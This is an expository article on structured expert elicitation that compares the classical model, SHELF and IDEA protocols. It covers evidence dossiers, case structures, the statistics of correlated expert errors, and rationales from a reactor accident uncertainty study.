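# Evidence dossiers and recorded rationales in structured expert elicitation

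## Expert elicitation and the three protocols

Structured expert elicitation is a fixed, documented procedure for obtaining probabilities, or whole probability distributions, from people who know a subject well. Analysts use it in nuclear safety, food safety, conservation and health care, mostly to supply numbers that a risk model or policy decision needs but nobody has measured. Three established protocols are the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in 1991; the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF); and the IDEA protocol. They differ in how much experts talk to one another and in how they combine the experts' judgments. They also differ in their documentation, which covers the evidence experts read beforehand, the reasons they give and the record of their discussion.

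### Why analysts ask experts, and why they need a procedure

Expert elicitation is used when adequate data are missing. Cooke and Goossens (1999), in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*, drew on a joint European and American study of nuclear accident models that ran through the 1990s. They treat elicitation as a substitute for experiments that are physically possible but too expensive, slow or harmful to carry out, and they prefer measurements where adequate ones exist. Experts may also know too little for elicitation to help. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, give the example of a new virus, where experts may be unable to narrow the likely range of the infection rate at all.

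A probability distribution is harder to collect than a best guess, but it shows how far the truth might be from that guess. This matters because analysts turn to experts when the distance could be large.

People are also poor at stating probabilities when asked for them directly. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan (2019) describes asking participants in his training courses for the probabilities that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million and more than 2 million Muslims in England and Wales. About 90 people answered in each order. On average, those asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities on both questions than those asked about 2 million first, because the first number acted as an anchor. In a smaller exercise, participants gave an upper limit for the duration of a taxi journey. Their first answers averaged about 90 minutes whether O'Hagan had asked for a limit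 they were 95% confident in or one they were "almost sure" of. He concedes that course participants are not a random sample, but he assigned the question order at random, and the anchoring pattern recurred in nearly every course. Overconfidence is a related problem. In some published studies, intervals that people called 95% certain contained the truth as little as 65% of the time.

Structured procedures exist to limit such errors, though specialists define "structured" in different ways. For Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, a structured protocol uses more than one expert, avoids free-form group discussion and asks questions whose answers could in principle be verified. Soares and colleagues require only that the analysts prepare a protocol in advance and follow it. The European Food Safety Authority's definition, which Sahlin (2024) repeats in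 *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, requires the process to be systematic, documented and reviewable. Some specialists take a stricter view and would reserve the word for methods that test experts against known answers. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, mention that view but accept that rigorous protocols without such a test also count as structured.

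### Basic terms

A *quantity of interest* is the precisely defined unknown that the experts judge. In July 2014 O'Hagan ran a workshop for a UK Department of Health project on long-term illness among people aged 85 and over. The quantity of interest was the percentage change, by 2035, in the number of long-term conditions per thousand people in that age group. With a vaguer phrase such as "illness in old age", each of the five experts could have answered a different question.

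A *quantile* is a value below which the expert puts a stated share of the probability. An expert who gives 2, 3 and 5 metres as the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of a flood's height thinks there is a 5% chance that the flood will be below 2 metres, a 50% chance that it will be below 3 metres and a 95% chance that it will be below 5 metres. The 50% quantile is the median.

The *facilitator* runs the elicitation and supplies no judgments, as O'Hagan did in 2014.

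A *seed variable* is a question that the analysts use to score the experts, because they know the true answer or soon will. Hanea and Nane imagine a panel that meets in November 2019 to forecast the share of unvaccinated children in Europe in 2030. As a seed variable, the analysts also ask about the share in 2015 to 2018, which the World Health Organization will report a month later.

*Aggregation* combines several experts' judgments into one. Mathematical aggregation uses a formula. For example, if two experts put the chance of an event at 20% and 40%, an equally weighted average gives 30%. In behavioural aggregation, the same two experts would discuss the question and agree on a joint figure, which need not be 30%.

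### How the three protocols work

In the classical model the experts judge separately, and the analyst weights them by their scores on the seed variables. Each expert typically gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every question and writes a *rationale*, an account of the evidence and reasoning behind the answers. The quantiles divide the possible values into four intervals with probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The analyst calculates the share of true seed values that fell into each interval. With M seed variables, observed shares s and stated probabilities p, the mismatch is 2M Σ s ln(s/p), which is zero for a perfect match. The calibration score is the probability of a mismatch at least that large if the expert's quantiles were right, so it runs from 0 to 1 and higher is better. An information score rewards narrower distributions. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores,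 or zero if the calibration score falls below a cut-off. The analyst uses these weights to average the experts' distributions. On the nuclear study's panel on how a plume of material disperses in air, eight experts answered 23 seed questions, and the cut-off gave five of them a weight of zero.

SHELF is a package of documents, templates and software that O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed at the University of Sheffield. Usually four to eight experts judge privately, discuss their judgments, then agree on a single distribution. Each expert first writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, which encourages thought about the whole range before a central figure can become an anchor. They then give the median and, in the most common version, the 25% and 75% quantiles. The facilitator reveals everyone's figures and asks the experts to explain their differences. The experts can keep their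 personal opinions when they settle on the final distribution. The facilitator asks them what a *rational impartial observer*, an imagined listener who had seen the judgments and heard the arguments, might reasonably believe. In the 2014 workshop, the group decided that such an observer would put a probability of 0.2 on an increase of more than 4%. The experts agreed on two further probabilities in the same way and approved a curve that O'Hagan fitted to all three. He reports that groups have always agreed when he put the question this way, though Hanea and colleagues note that later descriptions of SHELF allow an average if a group can't agree.

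IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate, and grew out of Australian government requests for help with biosecurity decisions. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) sets out the steps. The experts investigate the question, and each privately gives a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and, for quantities, their confidence that the truth lies between the limits. The analyst stretches or shrinks each interval to a common confidence level, often 80%. For example, if an expert gives a best guess of 10 and a lower limit of 4 at 60% confidence, the analyst moves the lower limit to 10 − 6 × (80/60) = 2. The experts then see one another's estimates under codenames and discuss them, with no pressure to agree. Each gives a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these with a formula,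 usually a plain average. On one question, about crown-of-thorns starfish on a part of the Great Barrier Reef, the first average was 10.16, although every expert except one had answered 0.50 or less. After discussion, three experts, including the outlier, revised their figures, and the average dropped to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14.

The starfish question shows why an analyst might want experts to talk, since a formula alone would have let one person's stray answer into the result. But it is a single chosen example, and discussion has its own risks. Junior experts may defer to senior ones, and a group that seeks agreement can become surer than its evidence warrants. Soares and colleagues therefore warn that consensus methods may produce distributions that are too narrow. O'Hagan, who has a stake in SHELF, counters that a distribution pooled by formula is not any person's belief,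 whereas SHELF's final curve at least represents the belief of an imagined person. Cooke and Goossens do not need the pooled distribution to be anyone's belief. They argue that people who accept a method of combination before seeing its results have no good reason to reject an unwelcome answer later. Experiments have not settled the dispute because, as Hanea and colleagues observe, nobody has compared the three protocols in a large enough study.

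### What each protocol requires on paper

The three protocols do not make the same documentary demands.

| Protocol | Shared evidence | Individual reasons | Record of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical model | A statement of the conditions to assume, with common reference material | A written rationale from each expert | None of the judgments, which experts do not debate |
| SHELF | A formal evidence dossier, which every expert reads before judging | Explanations during the discussion, with reference to the dossier where possible | Standard forms with an anonymised summary of the arguments and the group's final judgments |
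| IDEA | Background information, preferably after the first estimate | Comments that the team circulates for use in discussion | No standard form, but a general instruction to document all steps and results |

An *evidence dossier* is a document that summarises the relevant evidence for every expert. Researchers disagree about when to supply one because they worry about different biases in judgment. O'Hagan wants experts to have it from the start, because people otherwise rely on whatever evidence comes most easily to mind, often their own or the most recent. Hemming and colleagues fear that experts will anchor on the figures in it, including irrelevant ones. They therefore advise withholding it until the discussion, so that experts base their first estimates on their own sources. In the classical model, the main shared document is the *case structure*, a written statement of the conditions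 experts must take as given. Analysts may add published literature, provided it does not reveal the answers to the seed questions.

General accounts of the field tend to blur these differences. Hanea and colleagues describe all three protocols as collecting rationales along with the first private judgments. Soares and colleagues contradict themselves on IDEA, stating in their overview that it captures rationales for discussion or feedback but listing the failure to capture them among its drawbacks. The IDEA guide supports the overview, since it tells the team to compile the experts' comments on each question and return them with graphs of the estimates. Unlike the classical model, however, IDEA does not require each expert to write up their reasoning as a separate document.

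### Auditability, accuracy and comparability

A record of evidence and reasons might serve any of three purposes, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

*Auditability* is how far an outsider can trace a published number back to its question, evidence, reasons and calculation. Cooke and Goossens make it a condition for rational consensus, requiring that the data and processing tools be open to peer review and that competent reviewers be able to reproduce the results. O'Hagan values SHELF's completed forms, the *elicitation record*, because they let a recipient judge how far to adopt the distribution. A reviewer with the quantiles and seed answers from a classical-model study can recompute every weight without learning why the experts held their views. The SHELF forms preserve the experts' arguments, but they don't include a calculation that turns those arguments into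 a probability such as 0.2.

*Accuracy* concerns how close experts' judgments come to the truth, and whether events to which they give a 90% chance happen about nine times in ten. Dossiers and rationales can affect accuracy only if reading the evidence or writing out the reasons changes an expert's judgments. A rationale written after the expert has settled on the numbers may be useful to an auditor, but it doesn't change their accuracy. Seed variables can reveal that an expert is badly calibrated even when no reasons have been recorded.

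*Comparability* is whether a reader can attribute a difference between two estimates to a known cause. The experts in the 2014 workshop judged future illness on the assumption of "business as now", and a few days later the project sent them a questionnaire about other scenarios. Someone who saw both sets of figures without the conditions could easily think the experts had changed their minds. Similar confusion can arise within one panel. Cooke and Goossens warn that when analysts leave the background unstated, experts assume different things and add needless "noise" to the results. IDEA does not define whether a best guess is a mean, a median or a mode, so anyone comparing one with a SHELF median has to make an assumption and record it. In health economics, Soares and colleagues cite a review that found 40 modelling studies with structured elicitation and 112 with informal or indeterminate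 methods. Reporting was so poor that the reviewers had difficulty comparing the studies.

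## The evidence and conditions experts are given before they judge

Two experts may give different answers because they know different things or because they are assuming different circumstances. A SHELF dossier mainly addresses differences in knowledge, while the classical model's case structure mainly addresses differences in assumed circumstances. IDEA fixes the wording of the question but at first leaves experts to find their own evidence. Sharing documents also creates a risk, because a mistake in one reaches every expert.

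### Availability bias

People judge an event to be more probable when examples of it come easily to mind. Psychologists call this shortcut the availability heuristic and the resulting error *availability bias*. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan illustrates it with transport accidents. Aircraft and train crashes make headlines, but the far more common car crashes rarely do, so people tend to underestimate the risk of a car crash. He expects experts to favour their own evidence and recent evidence for the same reason.

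*Expert Elicitation for Long-Term Survival Outcomes* (Oakley, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes how the bias could arise in medicine. A doctor estimating the share of patients who will live more than two years may try to recall patients who did. If the long survivors were easier to remember, the estimate will be too high.

A dossier counters the bias by showing experts less memorable evidence while they judge. A doctor who remembers three remarkable recoveries can check how many of several hundred trial patients lived as long. But a dossier also makes the studies it includes easier to recall than those the compiler left out.

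### How a SHELF dossier is made

The first draft of the evidence dossier is based on research by the client, the organisation that wants the judgments. Once the experts have agreed to take part, they read this draft and send in any further evidence they have or know about. The final draft includes their additions, so a result known to only one expert can reach the whole group before anyone makes a judgment.

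The panel at O'Hagan's 2014 workshop on long-term illness shows why this step could matter. Its members were a statistician who modelled chronic disease, a director of public health, an officer for the allied health professions, a health policy analyst and an epidemiologist. An epidemiologist may know of a long-running study that a policy analyst has not read, while the analyst may know of a planned change in care that has not reached the journals.

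The experts review the dossier at the start of the workshop and return to it for each quantity of interest to pick out the relevant data. In 2014, this review, the training and a practice exercise filled the morning, and the group began on its quantity of interest at 14:15. During the discussion, the facilitator encourages the experts to explain their first judgments by pointing to specific evidence in the dossier. An expert who can't do so may still be right, because some expertise comes from unpublished experience. The other experts can then tell that the judgment rests on experience rather than on data they have all seen.

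### The TSD 26 template

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) evaluates whether new medicines are good value for the health service in England. It usually does so around the time a medicine is licensed, when cancer trials have often not run long enough to show how long patients will live. Statistical models that fit the trial data almost equally well can then give very different long-term predictions. Technical Support Document 26 (TSD 26), by Oakley and colleagues, explains how experts' judgments can help. NICE funded the document, but it is not formal NICE guidance.

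The NICE Decision Support Unit's *Evidence dossier template* accompanies TSD 26 and has the following headings.

| Heading | Contents |
|---|---|
| Notes for experts | The purpose of the dossier and a checklist for reviewing the draft |
| Abbreviations | A list for quick reference during the workshop |
| Overview | The background, the target population, the treatment, the main trial and the reason for the workshop |
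| Quantities of interest | A definition of each unknown |
| Evidence summary | A short account of the evidence in the dossier and its appendices |
| Survival data | The main trial results |
| Supporting evidence | Other trials of the treatment, then outside evidence such as long-term studies without random assignment |
| Appendix A | Details of the trial, including who could enter, how patients received the treatment, whether they could switch treatments and when their disease progressed |
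| Appendix B | General background and how the treatment works |
| Reference list | The sources |

The definitions come before the data, so experts know what to look for. In the overview, the compiler must point out any differences between the trial patients and the people whose survival the experts will judge. Each trial in the supporting evidence gets at most five bullet points, with a figure where useful, and the experts receive the full publications separately. This keeps the dossier short enough to use in a workshop, but the compiler therefore chooses which facts about each trial most experts will see.

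For the survival data, Oakley and colleagues recommend a Kaplan-Meier plot, which estimates the share of patients still alive at each point in time. They recommend including 95% confidence intervals and the number of patients still under observation. Without those counts, experts could easily miss that the end of a smooth-looking curve depends on only a few patients.

The paper also recommends that the dossier report the *hazard*, which is the risk of dying in a given period for those still alive at its start. Experts can misjudge the hazard when they read it from a survival curve. Suppose 100 patients enter a trial, 50 are alive after one year and none after two. The hazard doubles, from 50 deaths among 100 people in the first year to 50 among 50 in the second, but the curve is a straight line, which may suggest a constant risk.

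Two further comparisons help experts judge survival after the trial ends. One compares the characteristics of patients at the start with those of the patients still alive at the end, which may show that the survivors were younger or healthier to begin with. The other uses a table of survival in the general population, matched for age and sex. It matters most for older patients, many of whom would die of other causes even if the treatment worked perfectly.

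Oakley and colleagues keep the models' long-term predictions out of the dossier because an expert who sees a predicted curve may anchor on it. The facilitator can show such curves after the experts have given their private judgments. Oakley and colleagues would also exclude people who have already seen the predictions, unless they could not assemble a suitable panel otherwise. They would not exclude people who know the trial results, since this could rule out too many of the best-qualified doctors.

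Few published elicitations describe their dossiers in this much detail. Oakley and colleagues found six studies that had used structured elicitation for long-term survival. The team behind a melanoma study published its full evidence pack, including the trial's design, patient characteristics and survival curves. In a kidney disease study that used the classical model, experts received a "data book" that included model predictions, which the researchers acknowledged may have influenced the judgments. Of the other four reports, two gave little detail about the dossier's contents and two mentioned no dossier.

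Four of the 35 recent NICE cancer appraisals in the same review used structured elicitation. Experts received reading material in all four, but the reviewers could see only the companies' main public documents, not the appendices, which may have contained the dossiers. Forsyth et al. (2025), who graded the reporting of the same six studies and four appraisals, found a considerable lack of technical detail. They warn that this may prevent NICE committees from fully considering the experts' figures.

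TSD 26 has not yet changed practice much. *Structured Expert Elicitation for Long-Term Survival Estimates in NICE Appraisals*, by Thurgar, Hopmans Galofre and colleagues, covers appraisals published between March 2025 and May 2026. Long-term survival was a key issue in 47 of them, but only four included structured elicitation, and one of those cited TSD 26. Companies must have prepared some of these submissions before TSD 26 appeared, so the low count is weak evidence about how useful they find it. In two other appraisals, the committees noted the lack of structured elicitation as a weakness.

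### The classical model's case structure

A classical-model study often starts from a computer model. According to Cooke and Goossens, the analyst first identifies the model's uncertain inputs and checks whether existing measurements could supply a distribution for them. For each remaining input, the analyst works out what measurement would determine its value if anyone could make it, and the experts will predict the result. The analyst writes up this work as the *case structure* document, which the experts receive at their training session.

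The imaginary experiment has to concern something the experts know about. For example, the nuclear study used a model in which a plume's sideways spread at a distance *x* downwind equals *ax*<sup>b</sup>. Experts had experience with measurements of the spread but could not be expected to have views about *a* and *b*, which come from fitting a curve. The analysts therefore asked about the spread at several distances and calculated *a* and *b* from the answers.

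For each question, the analyst sorts the factors that could affect the result into two groups. The case structure fixes the values of some factors. The rest form the *uncertainty set*, and experts must allow for their unknown values when they answer. In the standard question, the analyst lists the fixed conditions, asks for quantiles for the experiment's result, and then names the factors whose values are unknown.

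Cooke and Goossens use cloud cover to illustrate the division. A case structure may state that clouds cover five eighths of the sky. An expert objects that high and low clouds let very different amounts of solar energy reach the ground. The analyst replies that cloud height belongs to the uncertainty set, so the expert should consider the effect of each kind of cloud and how likely each kind is.

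For example, suppose an expert thinks a plume has a 70% chance of spreading more than a kilometre sideways under high cloud but only a 20% chance under low cloud. If the expert puts the probability of high cloud at 40% and low cloud at 60%, the overall probability of that spread is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40, or 40%.

Suppose two experts agree on all these figures, but nobody has told them how to treat cloud height. If one silently assumes high cloud and the other low cloud, they will answer 70% and 20%, and a reader would mistake the difference for a large scientific disagreement. Cooke and Goossens expect this "noise" when the background is left unstated.

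The analyst could get the experts to agree by telling them to assume high cloud, but that would help only if the computer model also took cloud height as an input. Otherwise, the experts' answer of 70% would be too high for a model that has to cover skies with and without high cloud. The case structure must therefore match the assumptions of the model that will use the answers. For example, if a model assumes simple terrain, experts should not widen their distributions to allow for mountains.

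Whether experts are told the value of a single factor can make a large difference to their judgments. Cooke and Goossens note that the speed at which a contaminant settles on pasture may vary tenfold with the species of grass. Experts who are told the species can give a much narrower distribution than experts who must allow for several. Two studies could therefore publish very different intervals for "pasture" without either panel having made a mistake.

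The same method works for probabilities. Experts asked for the probability that a pump will fail may each imagine a different pump. Cooke and Goossens suggest asking how many of a million motor-driven pumps with a stated power rating will fail within 1,000 hours of continuous service. The pumps' maintenance, surroundings and air temperature can go into the uncertainty set.

Cooke and Goossens concede that an exhaustive list of relevant factors is seldom possible, so experts may still differ over something that nobody mentioned. A factor left unspecified can also link two questions. For example, if cloud height affects two quantities, both may turn out higher than expected on the same day. The analyst should look for such overlaps and ask the experts how probable it is that one quantity would exceed its median if the other did. An answer of 50% means that learning that one quantity exceeded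 its median would not change the expert's probability that the other did.

### The elicitation document and the dry run

The experts' questions are in a separate *elicitation document*. It explains the study's purpose, the conditions of participation, how to express uncertainty in quantiles and how the analysts will score the answers. After the questions come graphs, tables and other reference material that experts can consult. Cooke and Goossens include this material for convenience and because it often makes a question clearer.

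They recommend choosing a panel with different sources of knowledge, such as published articles, experimental data and computer modelling, rather than trying to give every expert the same knowledge. The study's budget may include time for each expert to research the questions and write a rationale. Shared tables therefore supplement the experts' own research, whereas a SHELF dossier is meant to contain all the most relevant evidence.

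Before the panel sees the documents, one or two people with experience in the field, preferably from outside the panel, test them in a *dry run*. They comment on whether the case structure and the questions are clear, whether the additional information is helpful, and whether the exercise takes too long. The analyst then revises both documents and sends them to the panel.

This test matters because classical-model experts give their judgments in individual sessions. If one panellist asks about high and low clouds during a session, the analyst's reply does not automatically reach the others. If a dry-run expert asks first, the analyst can add cloud height to the written question for everyone. However, one or two people are less likely to notice missing evidence than a whole panel, and in SHELF all the experts review the draft.

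### What IDEA leaves experts to find

Experts in an IDEA elicitation receive a detailed question before their first estimate, but little or no shared evidence. Hemming and colleagues want each question to specify such things as the time, place, method of investigation and units. At least two subject specialists, ideally from outside the group, check the draft for ambiguity and bias. The experts can also query the wording at an opening meeting. These steps serve some of the same purposes as a case structure, although the guide does not call for a separate list of factors left open.

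When experts work remotely, they have about two weeks to make their first estimates. Hemming and colleagues tell them to use all relevant sources and encourage them to consult anyone outside the group, but the experts may not discuss the questions with one another. Any material they submit goes to the whole group for the discussion. The project team can add its own data, recent trends and links at that stage.

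Oakley and colleagues are too broad in stating that all five of the main protocols, including IDEA, recommend an evidence dossier, though sometimes under another name, because experts using IDEA normally receive the shared evidence after their first estimate. With this timing, the first estimates show what experts believed before they read the same material, and an expert may have found a source that a central compiler would have missed. But an expert with little time to search may begin with a poor estimate and then not move far enough from it in the second round.

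To limit anchoring, Oakley and colleagues withhold only the model predictions from experts, while Hemming and colleagues withhold background figures in general. The better policy probably depends on the question. An expert judging ten-year survival needs to know how many patients were alive at the end of the trial, and would otherwise have to guess at a known figure. But when experts estimate the number of starfish on one reef, last year's count from a distant reef might influence their estimates more than its relevance justifies.

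### Selection and shared omissions

Whoever compiles a dossier can influence the result without supplying any judgments. Oakley and colleagues recommend that the company seeking approval for its medicine run the elicitation, which gives it control over the dossier's first draft. The company has an interest in predictions of long survival because they usually make a medicine look better value.

Oakley and colleagues recommend several safeguards. The company should present the evidence neutrally and can draw on the systematic literature review normally included in its submission. Experts should comment on the draft and add to it. The final submission should fully describe the data they received, so that NICE's independent assessors can examine it.

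These measures protect better against missing studies than against a slanted summary. Experts using the NICE Decision Support Unit's checklist consider whether the evidence is clear and complete and whether any key studies are missing. No item covers whether a favourable study is given too much prominence, though experts can raise this under additional comments. The template's instructions also allow discretion, since the dossier should include suggested literature "if deemed relevant". Outside assessors may detect a slant in the published description, but only after the experts have made their judgments.

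A dossier may also discourage experts from searching for themselves. Suppose each of eight experts, working separately, has a 20% chance of finding an obscure but important study. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8<sup>8</sup>, or about 83%. A single compiler would have to search much more thoroughly than any one expert to do as well. But separate searches help the panel less if the finder can't share the study. In the classical model, only the finder's judgment would benefit, while an IDEA group could read about the study before the second round.

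Errors of fact in a dossier are more dangerous than omissions. If one of eight experts gets a survival rate wrong in private notes, the other seven judgments are unaffected. The same mistake in a shared dossier can shift all eight judgments in the same direction, and the experts may then take their agreement as a sign that they are right.

If experts use trial results to form their judgments, an analyst who later combines their distribution with those results in a statistical model risks counting the same patients twice. Oakley and colleagues accept that this would be easier to avoid if experts had not seen the trial data, but they consider this restriction impractical and recommend checking for double-counting instead.

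### The cost of lost independence

An average of several judgments can be more accurate than a typical single judgment because some experts guess too high and others too low. This works less well if their errors tend to go in the same direction. Suppose *n* experts make judgments whose errors each have variance *s*², and any two errors have correlation *r*. The variance of the sum has *n* terms of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rs*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the mean:

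*s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*

Cooke and Goossens suggest eight experts as a rule of thumb. If eight judgments are independent, the variance of their mean is 0.125*s*², where *s*² is the variance of each judgment. If the correlation between judgments is 0.5, the variance of the mean is 0.5625*s*², four and a half times as large.

| Correlation between errors | Variance of the mean of eight judgments | Equivalent number of independent experts |
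|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125*s*² | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.2125*s*² | 4.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.344*s*² | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5625*s*² | 1.8 |

Recruiting more experts helps only a little when the correlation is high. As the panel grows, the variance approaches *rs*², so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand experts could not bring it below 0.5*s*².

Correlation also makes a panel look more reliable than it is. The expected variance among the experts' answers is *s*²(1 − *r*), so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. With eight experts, an analyst who wrongly assumed independence would divide this reduced variance by eight and estimate the variance of the mean as 0.0625*s*². The true variance of the mean would be nine times as large.

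These figures keep the size of each expert's error fixed, but a dossier is meant to reduce it by removing avoidable ignorance. To compare the two effects, we can divide each error into a part shared by all the experts and a part specific to the individual expert. If the shared part has a variance of 0.3 and the individual part a variance of 0.7, each judgment has a variance of 1, the correlation between judgments is 0.3, and the mean of eight judgments has a variance of 0.3 + 0.7/8 = 0.3875.

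If a dossier then fills gaps in the experts' individual knowledge and reduces the individual part to 0.3, the correlation rises to 0.5, because the shared part now makes up half of each expert's error variance. But the variance of the mean falls to 0.3 + 0.3/8 = 0.3375. Since the experts have become both more alike and more accurate, a rise in correlation does not by itself show that a dossier has done harm.

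A flawed dossier could easily reverse this gain, however. The dossier removed 0.4 from the variance of each expert's individual error but only 0.05 from the variance of the mean, because averaging already cancels most of the individual errors. If a slanted or incomplete dossier added 0.1 to the variance of the error the experts share, the variance of the mean would rise to 0.4375, which is higher than it would be with no dossier.

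A dossier can help much more if it reduces the shared part. Suppose it contains an important study that none of the experts knew, and this lowers the shared part from 0.3 to 0.2 while the individual part again falls to 0.3. The variance of the mean is then 0.2375. A compiler with limited time may therefore do more good by searching for unfamiliar evidence than by summarising papers most of the panel has read.

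All these variances are invented, and only experiments can show which effect is larger in practice. The formula also assumes a plain average, which IDEA normally uses, so the exact figures do not apply to the classical model's weighted average or to SHELF's agreed distribution, but the problem of shared errors applies to both. SHELF experts write down their first judgments privately so that they are not influenced by one another's figures, but by then they have all read the same dossier.

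## Rationales written by individual experts

Experts who have read the same documents can still disagree about what the evidence implies. Rationales in the classical model and comments in IDEA can show why, but neither protocol uses what the experts write to calculate the combined result.

### What the classical model asks for

In Cooke and Goossens's procedure, experts learn at the training session that they will have to write up their reasoning. Each expert then has an individual interview, normally lasting two or three hours. A specialist in probability leads it, and a second analyst who knows the subject also attends. Cooke and Goossens encourage experts to bring a rationale, at least in draft, because this helps to clarify technical points and meet deadlines.

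An analyst who reads an expert's draft rationale can catch mistakes that the estimate alone would not reveal, while there is still time to revise the answer. For example, an expert who assumed the wrong wind speed may give an estimate that looks reasonable, but the analyst can spot the misunderstanding in the calculation.

Cooke and Goossens concede that writing rationales can be a considerable burden, but they point out that an expert who has already consulted sources, built a model or run a computer code may need little extra time to write the work up. Experts who answer from long experience have no such work to draw on, so their task is harder, although readers probably need their explanations most.

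Cooke and Goossens leave the length and headings of a rationale to the organisers, and they set no format for the final report because the level of detail depends on the client's requirements. They allow unrestricted distribution of the rationales but limit access to records that link experts' names to their figures. Even so, a team could follow the procedure and print very little of what the experts wrote.

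### The reactor accident study

The joint nuclear study published a great deal of material. It began in 1991, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Commission of the European Communities started to examine the uncertainties in MACCS and COSYMA, two computer codes that estimate the harm a reactor accident could cause beyond the site. Their first joint report, the NRC's *Probabilistic accident consequence uncertainty analysis* (1995), covers two panels of eight experts, one on dispersion (the spreading of a plume in air) and one on deposition (the settling of particles and gases onto surfaces).

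The report has three volumes. Volume I describes the study, Volume II contains all 16 rationales with the experts' answers and short biographies, and Volume III contains the case structures and the weighting methods. By 1998 the partners had published six such reports in 13 volumes. *Probabilistic Accident Consequence Uncertainty Analysis*, by Boardman, Cooke and colleagues, has 403 pages of appendices on deposited material alone.

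The rationales differ greatly in length and method. In Volume II of the NRC report, Expert A's entry on deposition fills 36 pages, including tables, and Expert L's entry on dispersion fills 10.

Expert A had to estimate how fast iodine and particles of various sizes would settle on towns, meadows, forests and human skin. By agreement with the programme manager, Expert A used only familiar data and developed no new theories. In field experiments, particles' settling speeds ranged over five orders of magnitude, and researchers often did not know or report the particles' sizes. Expert A therefore relied on 180 wind-tunnel experiments with five surfaces, including artificial grass, gravel and water, and used an equation fitted to the results.

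Very small particles should reach a surface faster as they get smaller, because collisions with air molecules move them about more, but the first version of the equation did not predict this. Few measurements were available in the range where settling is slowest. Expert A refitted the equation to give small particles more weight, so that a particle 0.03 micrometres across counted 2.2 times as much as one 30 micrometres across. As a check, Expert A compared a prediction with a field experiment over sagebrush. The prediction was 0.17 centimetres per second and the measurement was 0.21.

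Critics could object that Expert A changed the fit to obtain an expected pattern, or that one sagebrush experiment is a weak test for forests and skin. Expert A also warned that no one could make the requested estimates accurately from the experiments. Readers could not learn any of this from the quantiles alone.

Expert L used handbook formulas simple enough to solve by hand. For the range around each median, Expert L cited comparisons between models and observations, which showed typical errors of 30% or 40% in the best circumstances and between 50% and a factor of two in routine use. Expert L then assumed that the 5% and 95% quantiles near the centre of the plume lay a factor of four either side of the median, but did not derive that factor in the rationale. If a factor of two represented one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, the quantiles would lie a factor of 2<sup>1.645</sup>,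 or about 3.1, from the median, so Expert L's choice was somewhat cautious.

### Tracing a disagreement

One question was about the concentration at the centre of a plume half a kilometre downwind, when the air cools by 2°C for every 100 metres of height. Four of the eight dispersion experts answered as follows. The figures are concentrations divided by the release rate, in millionths of a second per cubic metre.

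| Expert | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile | Main basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1.5 | 7.0 | 23.9 | Assumed errors in wind speed and plume spread, with an allowance for natural variation |
| J | 0.4 | 3.0 | 20.0 | Scatter in field experiments at Karlsruhe |
| L | 8.5 | 34.0 | 136.0 | A factor of four either way |
| M | 2.4 | 8.3 | 25.0 | 100 runs of a model with varied inputs |

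Expert L's median is higher than all three of the other experts' 95% quantiles. A reader who had only the numbers might suspect a typing error or a deep scientific dispute.

The rationales and tables point to a more ordinary cause, a difference in how far the two experts expected the plume to spread. A wider plume is less concentrated at its centre. Expert I calculated the sideways spread from fluctuations in wind direction and gave a median of 215 metres, while Expert L's median was 78 metres. This difference accounts for a factor of 2.8 in the nearly fivefold gap between their median concentrations, and the rest would come mainly from vertical spread.

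Meteorologists sort air into stability classes from A, in which plumes mix fastest, to F, in which they mix slowest. Experts I and J assigned the air in this question to class A. Expert L did not name a class, but the handbook's class B formula for open country gives a spread of 0.16 × 500/√(1 + 0.0001 × 500) = 78 metres. Expert L apparently judged the air to be more stable than the others did.

The experts also adjusted for averaging time differently. A plume averaged over an hour is wider than one averaged over ten minutes because the wind shifts. A common rule multiplies the spread by the ratio of the two times raised to the power 0.2, which here is 6<sup>0.2</sup> = 1.43. Expert I applied this factor only to the sideways spread. Expert M applied it to both the sideways and vertical spread in the questions about flat terrain. Expert L did not apply it to hourly averages, reasoning that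 the handbook formulas already held for periods of ten minutes to an hour.

The concentration at the centre of a plume is inversely proportional to the product of the two spreads. If the experts had started from identical figures, adjusting only the sideways spread would have reduced the concentration to 70% of its original value, and adjusting both would have reduced it to 49%. A reader who knows about these choices can attribute part of the disagreement to them.

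Rationales can also reveal that experts assumed different conditions, which is the "noise" that a case structure is meant to prevent. For a question about plume width 80 kilometres or more from the source, Expert I assumed a wind of 1.5 metres per second, while Expert J used a median of 6. Expert N thought the given figure of 3 extremely unlikely for such a long journey and calculated a higher one. A plume would take almost 15 hours to travel 80 kilometres at Expert I's speed and under 4 hours at Expert J's median.

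The same question, about the width containing 90% of the material, shows how a rationale can help a reader find a mistake. Expert I multiplied the plume's standard deviation by 3.29, which is correct for the bell-shaped distribution that both Expert I and Expert N assumed. Expert N's rationale gives the multiplier as 1.3, which would make the plume about two and a half times too narrow. The mistake may be in the calculation or only in the text, but no reader would have known to look for it if Expert N had supplied only the answers.

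The experts admitted that some of their figures had little evidence behind them. Expert I set the extreme limits for sideways spread "arbitrarily" at 0.25 and 1.75 times the median. Expert N also chose the factors for the extreme limits arbitrarily and suggested reconsidering them if time allowed. Expert J took the scatter from 27 experiments in neutral air (class D) because the other classes had too few experiments.

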